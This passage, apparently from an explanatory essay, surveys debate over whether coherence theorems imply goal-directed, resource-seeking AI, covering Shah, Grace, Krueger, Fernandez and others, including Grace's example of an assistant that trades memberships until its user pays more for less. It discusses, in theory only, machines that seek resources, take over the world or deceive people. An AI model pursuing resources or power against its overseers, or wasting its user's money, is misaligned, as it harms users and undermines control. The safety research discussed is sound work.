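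Theorems about machines that seek resources rely on the same kind of premise. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that extra resources allow the agent to achieve strictly higher utility, which is false for the twitching robot. Turner's result that most reward functions favour keeping options open applies to rewards for states. If we instead draw a utility for every history independently, and every action leaves equally many possible histories open, with the same probabilities, then every plan is equally likely to be best, including one that only twitches. This follows from the same swapping argument that showed the four umbrella plans were equally likely.

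### Pressure on conflicting preferences

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the axioms may make some behaviour more likely even if they rule none out. This is a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. Whether an agent is consistent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and finding a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't show that these are consistent.

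In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 without getting the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest. But if the program actually has preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then by its own standards it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and competitors that waste less may displace it.

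Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve rather than develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. An agent that no longer works against itself also wastes less, so it pursues its preferences more effectively.

A critic replied that we don't know how to identify preferences except through behaviour. If we infer them from behaviour, then any behaviour will again fit some consistent set of preferences. Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple is happy to sit there, and in the other, the couple can't agree on where to go. Both cars stay still for now, but the second is likely to move once the couple settles the disagreement. The example shows that an internal conflict can be real without showing in behaviour, but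 it doesn't show how to find one in a machine.

The argument also assumes that the conflicting preferences are about things like money and memberships. The twitching robot may have no preferences that could conflict, and Grace accepts that the argument may not apply in that case. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't be very strong in every case.

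### Simplicity as a test

Krueger accepted Shah's conclusion but thought that a version of the original argument could survive if it took complexity into account. A machine that receives 300 yes-or-no signals before it acts can face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ situations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store an arbitrary strategy as a table with a separate action for each situation. The strategy's indicator function is no easier to store, because it contains the same information. Any machine we can build must therefore follow some shorter rule, and Krueger suspects that for general intelligence this rule has to involve goals.

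The first part of this argument excludes nearly all strategies, but not the twitching robot, which follows a very short rule. Shah agreed that efficiency may favour machines with goals, but regarded this as an additional argument about the real world. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI safety theory, accepts that the representation is vacuous unless one restricts the utility functions, and concludes that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents. One reader of Shah's post proposed allowing only utility functions over states of the world. Shah replied that one then has to explain why a machine would have preferences about states.

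In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected-utility maximiser. A program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. One that modelled the whole world and chose the action with the best consequences would be longer and no more accurate. By contrast, it helps to predict a chess program by asking which moves would win. The choice of programming language changes the lengths by at most a constant.

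The length of the utility function can't by itself show whether a strategy pursues a goal, because a few simple instructions turn any strategy into its indicator function. A chess program's indicator function is nearly as simple as its strategy, even though the strategy pursues a goal. Fernandez avoids this problem by asking how the shortest program works. This requires telling whether the program treats something as a maximiser, but the post gives no precise criterion for that. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that simplicity can't distinguish maximising a utility function from minimising its negative.

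Fernandez also gives a version of the definition that depends on the observer, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by treating it as a maximiser. Shah replied that if meeting this definition were enough to make a system dangerous, harmless things would count as dangerous too. Some of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. A mouse also has goals and isn't dangerous. Another reader doubted that the test would help with a new machine, since you would have to work out how the machine behaves before you could compare it with a maximiser, and you could then check directly whether it deceives people.

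Shah makes an exception for machines that contain an explicit utility function and choose actions by calculating its expected value. A utility function that engineers can write down has to be fairly simple, and he expects that maximising a simple one would usually lead to goal-directed behaviour. The evidence for goal-directedness here comes from how the machine works, which an observer can't learn just from knowing that some utility function fits its behaviour.
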